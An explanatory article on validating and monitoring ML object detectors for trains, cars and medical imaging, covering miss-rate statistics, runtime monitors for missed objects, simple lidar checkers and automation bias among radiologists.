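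Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether two channels are independent. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a standard statistical test (χ²) checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, engineers retrain the network or change its structure. This would reveal channels that rely on the same features, but two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss the grey obstacle on grey ballast. Comparing which obstacles each channel misses would be a more direct test.

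Bad weather affects all the cameras at once. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect fog or a sandstorm from its own images and raise a fault, which would stop the train. Tesla's visibility check is meant to do something similar, and it apparently failed in some crashes involving glare and dust.

The model also generates only obstacles and degraded images, never a clear track, so it gives no false alarm rate. That rate could determine whether the design is practical, because the train brakes whenever one module disagrees.

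EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore say that the current railway standards alone cannot support certification, and turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect training.

The peer-reviewed version, also called *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, appeared at a workshop in October 2023. It describes the same five steps and reaches the same conclusion, that the hazard rate becomes acceptable under "certain not unreasonable assumptions". In December 2023, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues returned to how to estimate a network's error rate, an input to the rail calculation, in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

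### How many trials a low miss rate takes

Suppose a system detects every object in *n* independent trials. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers usually want this chance to be at most 5% before they rule out a rate as high as *p*, which requires:

- *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3 / *p*

If a network misses no objects in n trials, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, zero misses in 3,000 trials implies a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000.

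| Limit on the miss rate | Independent trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 5,000 (aircraft example) | About 15,000 |
| 1 in 830,000 (rail example) | About 2.5 million |

These numbers are minimums, because a single miss raises the required number of trials from about 3 / *p* to 4.7 / *p*. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. A network that misses one sign in 20,000 fails a quarter as often as the aircraft limit allows, but it would still have about a 50% chance of missing at least one sign in 15,000 trials. At two obstacles a day, one train would need more than 3,000 years to meet 2.5 million of them.

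Pai also calculates how many images engineers need to estimate the per-image miss rate. He wants the measured rate to lie within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the errors, gives the number:

- *n* ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393 images

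The images must be independent, so 12 images from one approach to a sign do not count as 12. If each approach supplies only one independent image, this test takes more than the 15,000 approaches needed to test the per-sign limit directly. Pai calls the number pessimistic and suggests that other statistical methods could reduce it, if their assumptions hold.

Gleirscher and colleagues hope to reduce the effort for rail with a method based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons someone must draw to own one of each kind. They divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Within a class, one image can change gradually into any other without the network's answer changing. If class *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of draws needed to see every class is:

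- E = ∫ (1 − Π(1 − e^(−*pᵢx*))) d*x*, for *x* from 0 to infinity

For ten equally common classes, this gives about 29 draws. Engineers would repeat such runs with random pictures of obstacles, then calculate how many runs it should take to find a further class of a given rarity that the network does not recognise. If that many runs reveal no new class, they can conclude with a stated confidence that no such class exists.

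Unlike a plain error count, the method directs attention to kinds of obstacle that the training may have left out. The rule of three still applies, though. If one obstacle in 10,000 belongs to an unrecognised class, engineers need about 30,000 random draws to be 95% sure of seeing one.

For road vehicles, the limit often comes from accident statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448 accepts several ways of justifying a limit, such as requiring a system to be at least as safe as comparable existing systems or to prevent more harm than it causes. The standard's worked example concerns false alarms. An emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers cause one such collision every 2 million km, the rule of three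 requires 6 million km of test driving without false braking. A safety factor of two would double that distance.

A limit on missed pedestrians requires the same kind of calculation, except that only kilometres with a pedestrian in the car's path count as trials. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard calculation gives infeasible test distances for self-driving cars. They reviewed proposals for reducing the distance and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them, and no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads.

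### Why changed conditions void the estimate

A test result applies to the version of the software that engineers tested. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) describes guidance in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, on estimating software failure rates from past use. The estimate holds only for exactly the same software. By that rule, engineers who retrain a network to fix one miss must start collecting usage data again from zero.

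The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. The overall rate is the sum of each condition's rate multiplied by its share of encounters:

- 95% by day, 5% at night: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.2%
- Half by day, half at night: 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%

A company that tests mostly by day and then runs a taxi service with half of its encounters at night would have a miss rate about five times higher than the one it measured, even with the same network. If the detector met the limit by day and at night separately, it would meet the limit for any mix of the two. This holds only as long as night-time encounters in operation resemble those in the test. New street lighting or a change in what people wear could make them differ, even if the software stays the same.

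Kaindl and Kramer suggest defining an "applicability domain" for each network, which is the range of inputs within which its error rates stay below set limits. They would let the network return no answer for inputs outside that range. In their example, a Californian highway and an old Italian city might need separate models. The car would then have to recognise which of the two it is in, and that recognition has its own error rate.

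### Carrying a target from clear weather into rain

Engineers can test whether a target met in one condition still holds in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, did so in October 2026 with lidar detectors for cars. Their target limits the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, averaged over frames, but does not limit misses. They tested limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, plus looser limits of 5% and 10% to explore how the test behaves.

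Each detector consists of four separately trained networks. One measure of uncertainty rises when the networks' estimates of an object's position and size differ more, and another rises when their confidence scores for the object's existence are lower. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that met the limit in one condition and used it unchanged in another. They switched between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two collections of street recordings, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector.

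The result depended on what counted as an independent trial. When the researchers counted each frame as a separate trial, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite answer. The 1% target consistently failed for one of the two measures when they applied the nuScenes threshold to KITTI, and it sometimes failed after a change of distance. In rain, they found violations only at the looser limits.

But frames from one recording are not independent, because consecutive frames, taken half a second apart, show the same cars in the same weather. When the researchers counted whole recordings instead, only five of the 240 tests were conclusive, all of them positive and all at the 10% limit. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, 24 of them made in daytime rain. At the 1% limit, the researchers needed at least 299 recordings per condition to select a threshold and another 368 to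 test it. Testing required more recordings because they allowed a smaller chance of error there.

The study found that two of the best-known public datasets are too small to show whether rain or distance pushes the miss rate above even 1%, a far looser limit than the rail or aircraft examples require. It therefore doesn't establish that either one does. A developer who counted frames would have been more confident than the data justified.

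The most widely used measure of how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections can improve even when a larger share of detections is wrong. In one test, it rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856 (1 is perfect separation), while the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from 9% to 17%. Rainy scenes contained more wrong detections, and these were spread differently over the frames.

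The thresholds that met the 1% target after a transfer let through at most 29% of the correct detections. Each correct detection that the system rejects is a real car missing from the planner's input. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, on the share of real cars reported to the planner, with the same test in each condition.

### The case against quoting such numbers

Aviation and automotive standards deliberately avoid assigning failure probabilities to ordinary software, because a programming error is either present or absent. They rely on careful development to remove errors, with more care where the consequences are worse. Critics can argue that a trained network is also software, and that assigning it a probability such as 2 × 10⁻⁴ treats a design flaw as a random failure.

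Kaindl and Kramer reply that training works by generalising from examples, so some errors will always remain even with careful development. Careful development alone therefore doesn't establish how many remain. Kaindl and Kramer believe that measured error rates could eventually make safety cases for trained components stronger than those for ordinary software. Dong and colleagues likewise consider it unrealistic to show that a network never errs, and more useful to show that its errors are rare enough. European aviation regulators have proposed linking safety limits to the performance of trained models, and Pai expects this to become mandatory.

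This reply works for measured rates but is weaker for theoretical guarantees. Kaindl and Kramer hoped to use mathematical upper bounds on a network's error, but acknowledged in 2020 that the best available bounds were orders of magnitude higher than the measured errors.

Another objection is false precision. Nobody could confirm a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour by testing, and anyone who quotes it without stating the independence assumption misleads the reader by a factor of up to 10 million. But only the calculation reveals this factor. A designer who just described the six channels as "diverse" would not learn that one shared blind spot in 830,000 obstacles uses up the entire allowance. The calculation is worth doing when choosing a design, but its result is not evidence that the train is safe.

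The hardest objection to answer is that a low average miss rate can hide frequent misses in rare cases. Pai's formula weights each error by how often the input occurs, so a network that always misses people in wheelchairs can still have a low miss rate if it rarely encounters them. Engineers can set a separate limit for each group and condition, but each limit then needs its own evidence. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 independent encounters without a miss. If heavy snow accounts for one encounter in 1,000, collecting 2,995 snow encounters through ordinary driving would take about 3 million encounters in total. Developers can seek out snow deliberately, as Patel and Jung recommend for rare conditions, but only if they know in advance which conditions to look for.

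## Detecting a missed object while the system is running

Developers can test a detector only in the conditions they think of, so some misses will first happen in operation. A runtime monitor has to detect and signal these silent output errors while the car can still respond.

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht describe what ISO 26262 expects of such a safety mechanism. Engineers list the faults that could cause harm, design a way to detect each one, and decide how the system should react. They then measure diagnostic coverage, the share of faults the mechanism detects. "False negative" is too broad an entry for the list of faults, because a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle can have different consequences.

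A missed-object monitor's coverage is its recall, the share of misses that trigger an alert. Its false alarm rate is the share of frames without a miss that trigger one. Both numbers are needed to judge a monitor, because one that raises an alert on every frame has perfect recall.

The alert also has to come early. In the stopped-vehicle example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a monitor that responds only when the tracker drops the vehicle leaves at most five frames before a crash.

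### Why confidence scores are a poor alarm

An object detector gives confidence scores only to the bounding boxes it outputs. A low score can warn that a box may be wrong, but a missed pedestrian has no box and so no score. More elaborate measures of uncertainty can have the same gap. Patel and Jung compare the boxes of four networks but calculate uncertainty only for objects that at least three of the networks report. If only two networks find a car, it gets no uncertainty value, even though the networks disagree about it.

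Even when a detector misses an object, the scores of the boxes it does output can indicate that the image is difficult. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested a classifier that uses only a detector's confidence scores to predict whether the detector missed anything in the image. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.85, depending on the detector and the dataset. AUROC is the probability that a random image with a miss gets a higher alarm score than a random image without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

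A simpler use of the scores can do worse than chance. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, treated a frame as suspicious if a lidar detector's highest score in that frame was low, and got an AUROC of 0.436. They suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which makes a high maximum score more likely. Scores can therefore carry some information about the scene as a whole, but don't show where the missing object is.

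### Disagreement across time and between cameras

Early monitors looked for inconsistencies in the detector's own output. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) used two kinds. If a tracker predicts a car at some position and the detector reports nothing there, the detector may have missed it. The detector may also have missed a car if it finds the car in the right-hand image of a stereo camera but not in the left-hand one. To check for this, the method estimates how far the car should shift between the two images, moves its box by that amount, and looks for a matching detection.

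Many inconsistencies have causes other than a missed object, such as tracker drift or another vehicle blocking one camera's view. A classifier therefore separates real misses from false alarms, using features such as the position and size of the box and its overlap with other boxes.

The researchers trained the system on images from a video game and tested it on cars in KITTI's street recordings. For three detectors, the classifier's average precision was 0.87 to 0.94 for inconsistencies over time and 0.77 to 0.88 for inconsistencies between cameras. Treating every inconsistency as a miss gave an average precision of 0.65 to 0.87 over time and 0.54 to 0.81 between cameras.

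These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they cover only misses that produced an inconsistency. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot catch a car that the detector never reports. It would miss the pedestrian by the van for the same reason.

A comparison with a source outside the detector could catch her. Hu, in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, proposes comparing the detector's output with a reference list from another sensor, another vehicle or a central model of the surroundings. For each object on that list, the program finds the best-matching detection and calculates:

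- Match = overlap (IoU) × agreement between the labels
- Missed share = 1 − match

A table gives the agreement between labels, for example 1 for a car reported as a car and 0.9 for a truck reported as a car. A pedestrian with the right label and an IoU of 0.6 has a missed share of 0.4, and one with no box has a missed share of 1. The average missed share over the list is the frame's false negative rate. Hu treats the reference as correct, so an object missing from both lists goes unnoticed, and a phantom object in the reference counts as a miss.

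### Internal features and discarded candidates

A detector can miss an object even when its feature maps respond strongly at the object's position. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) uses these responses to monitor a traffic sign detector. The monitor finds strongly activated regions where the detector reported nothing. A second network then uses the feature values from each region to predict whether the detector missed a sign there.

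On Belgian street images, 89.9% of the monitor's alerts were correct at a recall of 80%. The figure was 90.8% on German images, which neither network had trained on, and fell to 76.5% on Belgian images with simulated fog. The recall covers only signs that produced a strongly activated region, so recall over all missed signs could be lower.

Rahman and colleagues also tested methods that re-examine the candidate boxes the detector had discarded. At the same recall, only 28.9% of alerts were correct with one method and 49.0% with another. Miller and colleagues found that the detector often produces a well-placed box for a missed object, then rejects or suppresses it. But that box is one of many candidates, and most of them are background.

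Lowering the detector's threshold was no substitute for a monitor either. At a threshold of 0.5, the sign detector missed 25% of Belgian signs in ordinary images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. It would have had to accept every candidate to bring the miss rate in rain or fog back down to about 25%.

Two monitors from 2026 also use internal features, but they assess whole frames rather than regions. Keser and Knoll's monitor combines features from four layers of a camera detector to predict whether the detector missed any vehicle or person. Its AUROC ranged from 0.716 for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, a large and varied set of driving images, to 0.912 for DETR on KITTI. At the chosen settings, the monitor failed to flag 3% of the frames with a miss for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K and 21% for DETR on KITTI. Keser and Knoll do not report false alarm rates, so the 3% may have come with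 many false alarms. Some apparent false alarms were probably reasonable, because KITTI's annotators had left out a few vehicles and bicycles.

Yatbaz and colleagues do report false alarm rates, for a monitor of the lidar detector CenterPoint. Their program calculates five statistics for each feature channel, such as the mean and the maximum. A small network uses these statistics from four frames to predict whether the detector missed a road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car. The test set had 6,019 frames from nuScenes, 918 of which contained a miss.

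| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At a recall of 90%, these rates imply about 830 correct alerts and 3,300 false ones. An alert therefore raises the probability that a frame contains a miss only from 15% to about 20%. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor is better as a supporting signal than as a standalone alarm.

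A version of the monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones (an AUROC of 0.697 compared with 0.692). This would be valuable if it gave warning before a miss began, but misses often last for several frames, so the monitor may be responding to misses that have already started.

### Unfamiliar images

Another approach is to detect images that differ from the training data, on the assumption that a network is less reliable on them. These methods typically measure how far the network's internal features for an image are from its features for the training images.

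*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three of these checks for unfamiliar input could tell when YOLOv8 had missed a person. On ordinary COCO photographs, their AUROC was 0.525 to 0.543, hardly better than chance. The detector had been trained on similar photographs, so the images with misses were not unfamiliar. On drawings, tattoos, bad-weather photographs and other unusual images, two of the checks did better, scoring 0.66 and 0.69. Such a check may therefore help when a car encounters a new type of sign, but it is unlikely to reveal that the detector has missed an ordinary pedestrian whose legs are hidden.

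Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose image network. It is trained to make the two representations agree on images where the detector found everyone and differ on images where it missed someone. Its AUROC on COCO was 0.929.

With the monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% across all images. This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images. On the unusual images, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim that the detector finds 85% of people in new kinds of image as well, which contradicts their results. The monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector, and they did not measure the delay this would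 cause.

### Checking raw range data

A car can also look for solid objects without identifying them. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a lidar algorithm that does this with geometry instead of a neural network. The lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams in each direction, and the algorithm measures the slope of the line between neighbouring points where the beams hit something. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If it changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm reports an obstacle.

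This makes it possible to prove when the algorithm will work. Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle on a flat road. The slope then rises from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more, above the limit of 10°. The algorithm therefore cannot overlook the obstacle, whether it is a pedestrian, a deer or a fallen crate.

Because the beams spread out, a distant obstacle has to be taller for two of them to hit it. One of the lidars in the paper has 64 beams covering 20°. If they were evenly spaced, two beams would be certain to hit an obstacle about 44 cm tall at 40 m, or about 22 cm tall at 20 m. A standing child is easily tall enough, but someone lying in the road might not be until the car is quite close.

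The proof also requires that at least one beam reach the road in front of the obstacle and that the beams return to the sensor. Fog and smoke weaken the beams. From typical values, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the lidar's range falls to a tenth in haze and to a hundredth in dense fog, so a range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m or 0.75 m. The lowest beam of that lidar first reaches the road 6.7 m away, so the check would have almost no working range in haze and none in dense fog.

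### Different sensors and different networks

As in the rail example, a second detector helps only if it finds objects the first one misses, so its miss rate on those objects matters more than its average miss rate.

Different sensors fail for partly different reasons. A lidar supplies its own light, so it can work on an unlit street where a camera receives too little. But some conditions impair both sensors. Dense fog shortens a lidar's range, and simulated fog more than doubled the misses of Rahman and colleagues' camera-based detector. A parked van can block the view of both. Glare apparently caused both Tesla's cameras and its visibility check to fail.

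Two networks can also share a weakness through their training data. If nobody in the training images wears reflective clothing, both networks may miss a road worker even if their designs differ, and their agreement would look like evidence that the road is clear. Patel and Jung's four networks are particularly likely to share such gaps because they have the same design and differ in their random starting values. Separate training sets are better, but they can still omit the same things if developers collected them in the same cities and seasons.

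None of these studies measured how often a camera network and a lidar network miss the same object. The nearest figure comes from Ramanagopal and colleagues, who compared their two checks on their best detector. On KITTI, the check over time flagged 1,335 possible misses and the stereo check flagged 1,509, with only 493 in common, so using both finds many more misses than using either alone. However, both checks depend on the same detector, so neither flags a car that the detector never reports.

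### Rare misses and false alerts

Most of these tests contained far more misses than a good detector would produce on the road. Suppose a detector has one relevant miss in 100,000 frames, and a monitor catches 90% of misses with a false alarm rate of 1%. In 10 million frames:

- Misses: 100, of which the monitor catches 90
- Frames without a miss: 9,999,900, of which 1%, or 99,999, trigger a false alert
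- False alerts for each correct one: 99,999 / 90 = about 1,100

At ten frames a second, the monitor raises a false alert every ten seconds on average and catches a real miss about once every three hours. The table shows how the result depends on the false alarm rate, with recall fixed at 90%.

| False alarm rate | False alerts for each correct one | Average time between false alerts |
|---|---|---|
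| 1% | 1,100 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 110 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 0.01% | 11 | 17 minutes |
| 0.001% | 1.1 | 2 hours 47 minutes |

The monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.001% for about half of its alerts to be correct. The lidar monitor's rate at the same recall was 64.2%. At that rate, the monitor in this example would produce about 71,000 false alerts for each correct one.

The same effect explains why the sign monitor did so well. The detector it checked missed a quarter of the signs, so there were many misses to find. If misses were 1,000 times rarer and false alerts stayed as frequent as before, the share of correct alerts would fall from 89.9% to less than 1%.

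The calculation somewhat overstates the nuisance, because false alerts tend to come in runs. A reflection that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably do so in the next, and the car could treat the run as one alert. Runs also mean that waiting for three alerts in a row removes fewer false ones than it would if frames were independent. The wait delays the response by 0.2 seconds. Designers can also limit the monitor to the area that matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception* does this by counting a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest ahead of the car.

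### Responding to an alert

With 1,100 false alerts for each correct one, a response is worthwhile only if one unnecessary response does less than 1/1,100 of the harm that a correct one prevents. Full braking in dense traffic could easily exceed that limit, but slowing down a little probably stays below it. With the braking figures from the earlier stopping example, reducing speed by 20%, from 50 to 40 km/h, shortens the stopping distance by about 30%, from 20.7 m to 14.4 m.

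The response to a possible missed object should depend on how strong and specific the evidence is. A monitor that evaluates whole frames gives no position for the missing object, so the planner cannot steer around it and can only slow down. Lidar points from something solid in the car's lane are much better evidence and may justify braking hard.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) bases the car's response on where the missed obstacle is. If the lidar check finds an obstacle in the car's own lane that the network missed, the car brakes. If the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, the car only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles further to the side. If the planner can accept the obstacle's position as input, the check first sends it the position so that it can compute a new path. The check overrides the planner only if the new path is also unsafe.

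A stopping rule that ignores distance can cause many unnecessary stops. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) examines a robot that stops for anyone in line with its path, however far away. An earlier laboratory study with one participant reported no misses for the robot but false positives in 65.0% of frames. The paper shows that both results should be expected from the rule itself if the robot locates people accurately from side to side. The rule still doesn't protect anyone the robot never detects.

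Engineers often choose a controlled stop as the safe state, the condition a system enters when it cannot safely continue. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is. It may be hit from behind in a motorway lane, especially in fog, or by a train on a level crossing. Pulling over to the roadside is often better, but the car has to perceive the roadside, and the alert has just indicated that its perception may be unreliable. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman because it moved after a collision instead of staying put.

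The right response also depends on how long the problem lasts. After a single alert, a car may only need to slow down until the next few frames arrive. If alerts continue because of fog, the car could slow to a speed that suits its reduced detection range and leave the road at the next safe place. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying without the network.

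Alerts are also useful when the car doesn't act on them at the time. Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped the suspected misses from recorded drives in Oxford and found several junctions with about twice as many per frame as similar junctions nearby. Developers can use such records to decide where to test and which images to label. False alerts matter much less here, because they take up a reviewer's time instead of making a car brake.

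### The case for a simple checker

The monitors that read a network's features are themselves trained networks, so they can fail in ways nobody predicted. The Simplex architecture, which comes from control engineering, avoids this by pairing a capable component that engineers cannot verify with a simple one that they can. *Perception Simplex* applies the idea to driving. A neural network drives the car, and a simple lidar check that engineers can verify looks for obstacles the network has missed. If the check finds one on a collision course, it stops the car.

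The check also limits how fast the car may drive, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With the braking figures used above, a detection range of 75 m allows about 105 km/h, if the obstacle is tall enough for the check to find at that distance. A range of 7.5 m allows about 26 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues support their case with four fatal crashes that have public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path, and the fourth was the Tempe crash. All four involved something solid that a check that doesn't rely on object classes could in principle have found.

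The checker needs perception too, because it has to separate obstacles from the road surface and judge which of them matter. *Perception Simplex* largely avoids that judgment, but as a result the car stops unnecessarily. According to *Synergistic Simplex*, the earlier design treats the whole field of view as the car's own lane, and its only response is a full stop. The newer design reduces these stops by taking the lane boundaries from the neural network, so its checker relies partly on the component it is supposed to check.

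Under the 2026 paper's condition, the checker may use an output of the network only if that output neither feeds into the network's obstacle detection nor depends on it. The checker may use lane detection, for example, but not a shared preprocessing step, because one error there could make both the network and the checker miss the same obstacle.

This condition gives less assurance than it seems to, because in the test system one end-to-end network detects both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar input. Glare or an unfamiliar road could therefore affect both at once. If the network misses a stationary car and also misplaces the lane boundary, the checker may ignore the car as well. The paper's guarantee does not cover this case. By the paper's calculation, the risk is then at least as high as with the earlier design, though no higher than without a checker.

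Both designs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, although the guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away from the car. A lidar check for solid obstacles can't replace a detector that reads signs, because a car that misses a No Entry sign may have a clear road ahead.

It is true that a checker can miss things, as the objection holds. But engineers can say in advance how tall an obstacle must be, at what distance and in what weather, for the lidar check to find it, which they cannot do for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. A checker is therefore well worth having for a broken-down truck on a motorway in clear air, though neither design guarantees detection of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

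## When a person is expected to catch the miss

Because no monitor catches every miss, many systems also rely on a person. A radiologist examines the scan the software has marked, a guard stands next to the weapons scanner, and a driver watches the road while the car steers. If the software misses one object in 100, and the person misses one in 20 of those, together they miss one in 2,000.

This calculation has the same weak point as the one for the freight train with six detection channels. It depends on the person's miss rate for objects that the software missed, which can be much higher than their usual rate. An object that is hard for the software to find may also be hard for people, and someone who has seen the software's output may search less carefully.

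### Automation bias

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. They also describe the opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the information a system gives them. Automation bias can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to make what researchers call an omission error, doing nothing because no alarm came.

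A missed object is harder to catch than a false alarm because it gives the person nothing to check. Suppose a scanner flags 20 of 1,000 visitors to a stadium. The guards can check every alarm by searching those 20. To look for misses, they would have to search the other 980, and the scanner would then save them almost no work.

### Mammograms with unmarked cancers

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when software fails to mark a cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The software marked possible signs of cancer, with an average of about two marks per case. A human reader then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

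An earlier British trial had found that the marks did not significantly affect readers' average accuracy. However, the software had missed the cancer in only about 16 of the trial's 180 cases. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

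| What the software did with the cancer | Readers with marks missed | Readers without marks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 19% | 10% |
| Marked only other places (11 cancers) | 47% | 34% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 79% | 54% |

Readers who did not see the software's marks missed 54% of the unmarked cancers but only 10% of the correctly marked ones, so the cancers that the software missed were also harder for people to detect. The miss rate for unmarked cancers was 25 percentage points higher among readers who saw the software's output. Excluding six cancers that were probably undetectable on a mammogram, the miss rates for unmarked cancers were 67% with the software and 46% without it.

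The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with marks also missed more of the correctly marked cancers (a 9-point gap) and recalled fewer healthy women (10% compared with 14%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that this group may have been less inclined to recall anyone. If that explains the 9-point gap, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points.

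These rates show how far the simple multiplication can be off. Suppose the software leaves 10% of cancers unmarked and readers usually miss 20% of cancers:

- If the two miss cancers independently, both miss 10% × 20% = 2%.
- If the unmarked cancers are also harder for people, both miss 10% × 46% = 4.6%.
- If the missing marks also influence the readers, both miss 10% × 67% = 6.7%.

The exact values depend on the cases the researchers chose, but a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of about three.

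Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may stop searching too soon when they see no marks, or they may notice something suspicious but decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) gives some support for the second explanation. In one experiment, a mark in the wrong place made participants more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass, although the same laboratory did not always find this effect. Telling readers to search the whole image would help only with the first problem, and the readers in the 2004 study already had instructions to examine the films before looking at the marks.

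Readers can reasonably take the absence of marks as reassuring. In the earlier trial, the software left only one or two cancers completely unmarked in each set of 60 cases. The new set contained nine such cancers, and nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten readers who later returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before. People may therefore keep trusting software that has become much less reliable, for instance after a hospital starts using it on a different group of patients.

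### Radiologists and deliberately wrong results

More recent experiments use simulated AI so that researchers can decide when it is wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked radiologists whether each of 90 chest X-rays required a follow-up CT scan, a more detailed X-ray examination. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists read all 90 once without AI and three times with what they believed were different AI programs, with at least a month between sessions. In the simulated results, the researchers had labelled four of the cancers "normal" and eight of the healthy patients "abnormal".

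| Session | Missed, of the four cancers labelled "normal" |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% |
| AI result supposedly kept in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| AI result supposedly deleted | 26.7% |
| AI result supposedly kept, with a box around each suspicious area | 20.7% |

The same people read the same X-rays in every session, so differences between readers cannot explain the increase. But the analysis covered only five radiologists and 20 decisions per session on these cancers. The 95% confidence interval was 0.4% to 16.0% without AI and 21.5% to 46.9% in the second session listed. The boxes seemed to help even though the wrongly labelled cancers had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the readers effort, which left them more attention for images without boxes. Practice could also have contributed, because the session with boxes always came last.

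False alarms misled the radiologists as well. On the eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal", the share of unnecessary follow-ups rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% with it. Having something to check does not always lead people to reject a false alarm. The more important difference is that accepting a false alarm leads to a CT scan, which would probably show that the healthy patient has no tumour, while a radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" does not order one.

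Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The simulated AI suggested the right category for the first ten, to build trust, and the wrong one for 12 of the other 40. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers read each of 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Some of the AI's findings were false alarms.

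| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | With a false alarm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans showed no change, which is evidence that not everyone follows the computer. However, that result concerns false alarms, so it does not show that experienced readers would also find an aneurysm the AI had missed. The mammogram figures compare performance with wrong suggestions to performance with right ones, rather than with no AI, so they probably overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt the readers' performance.

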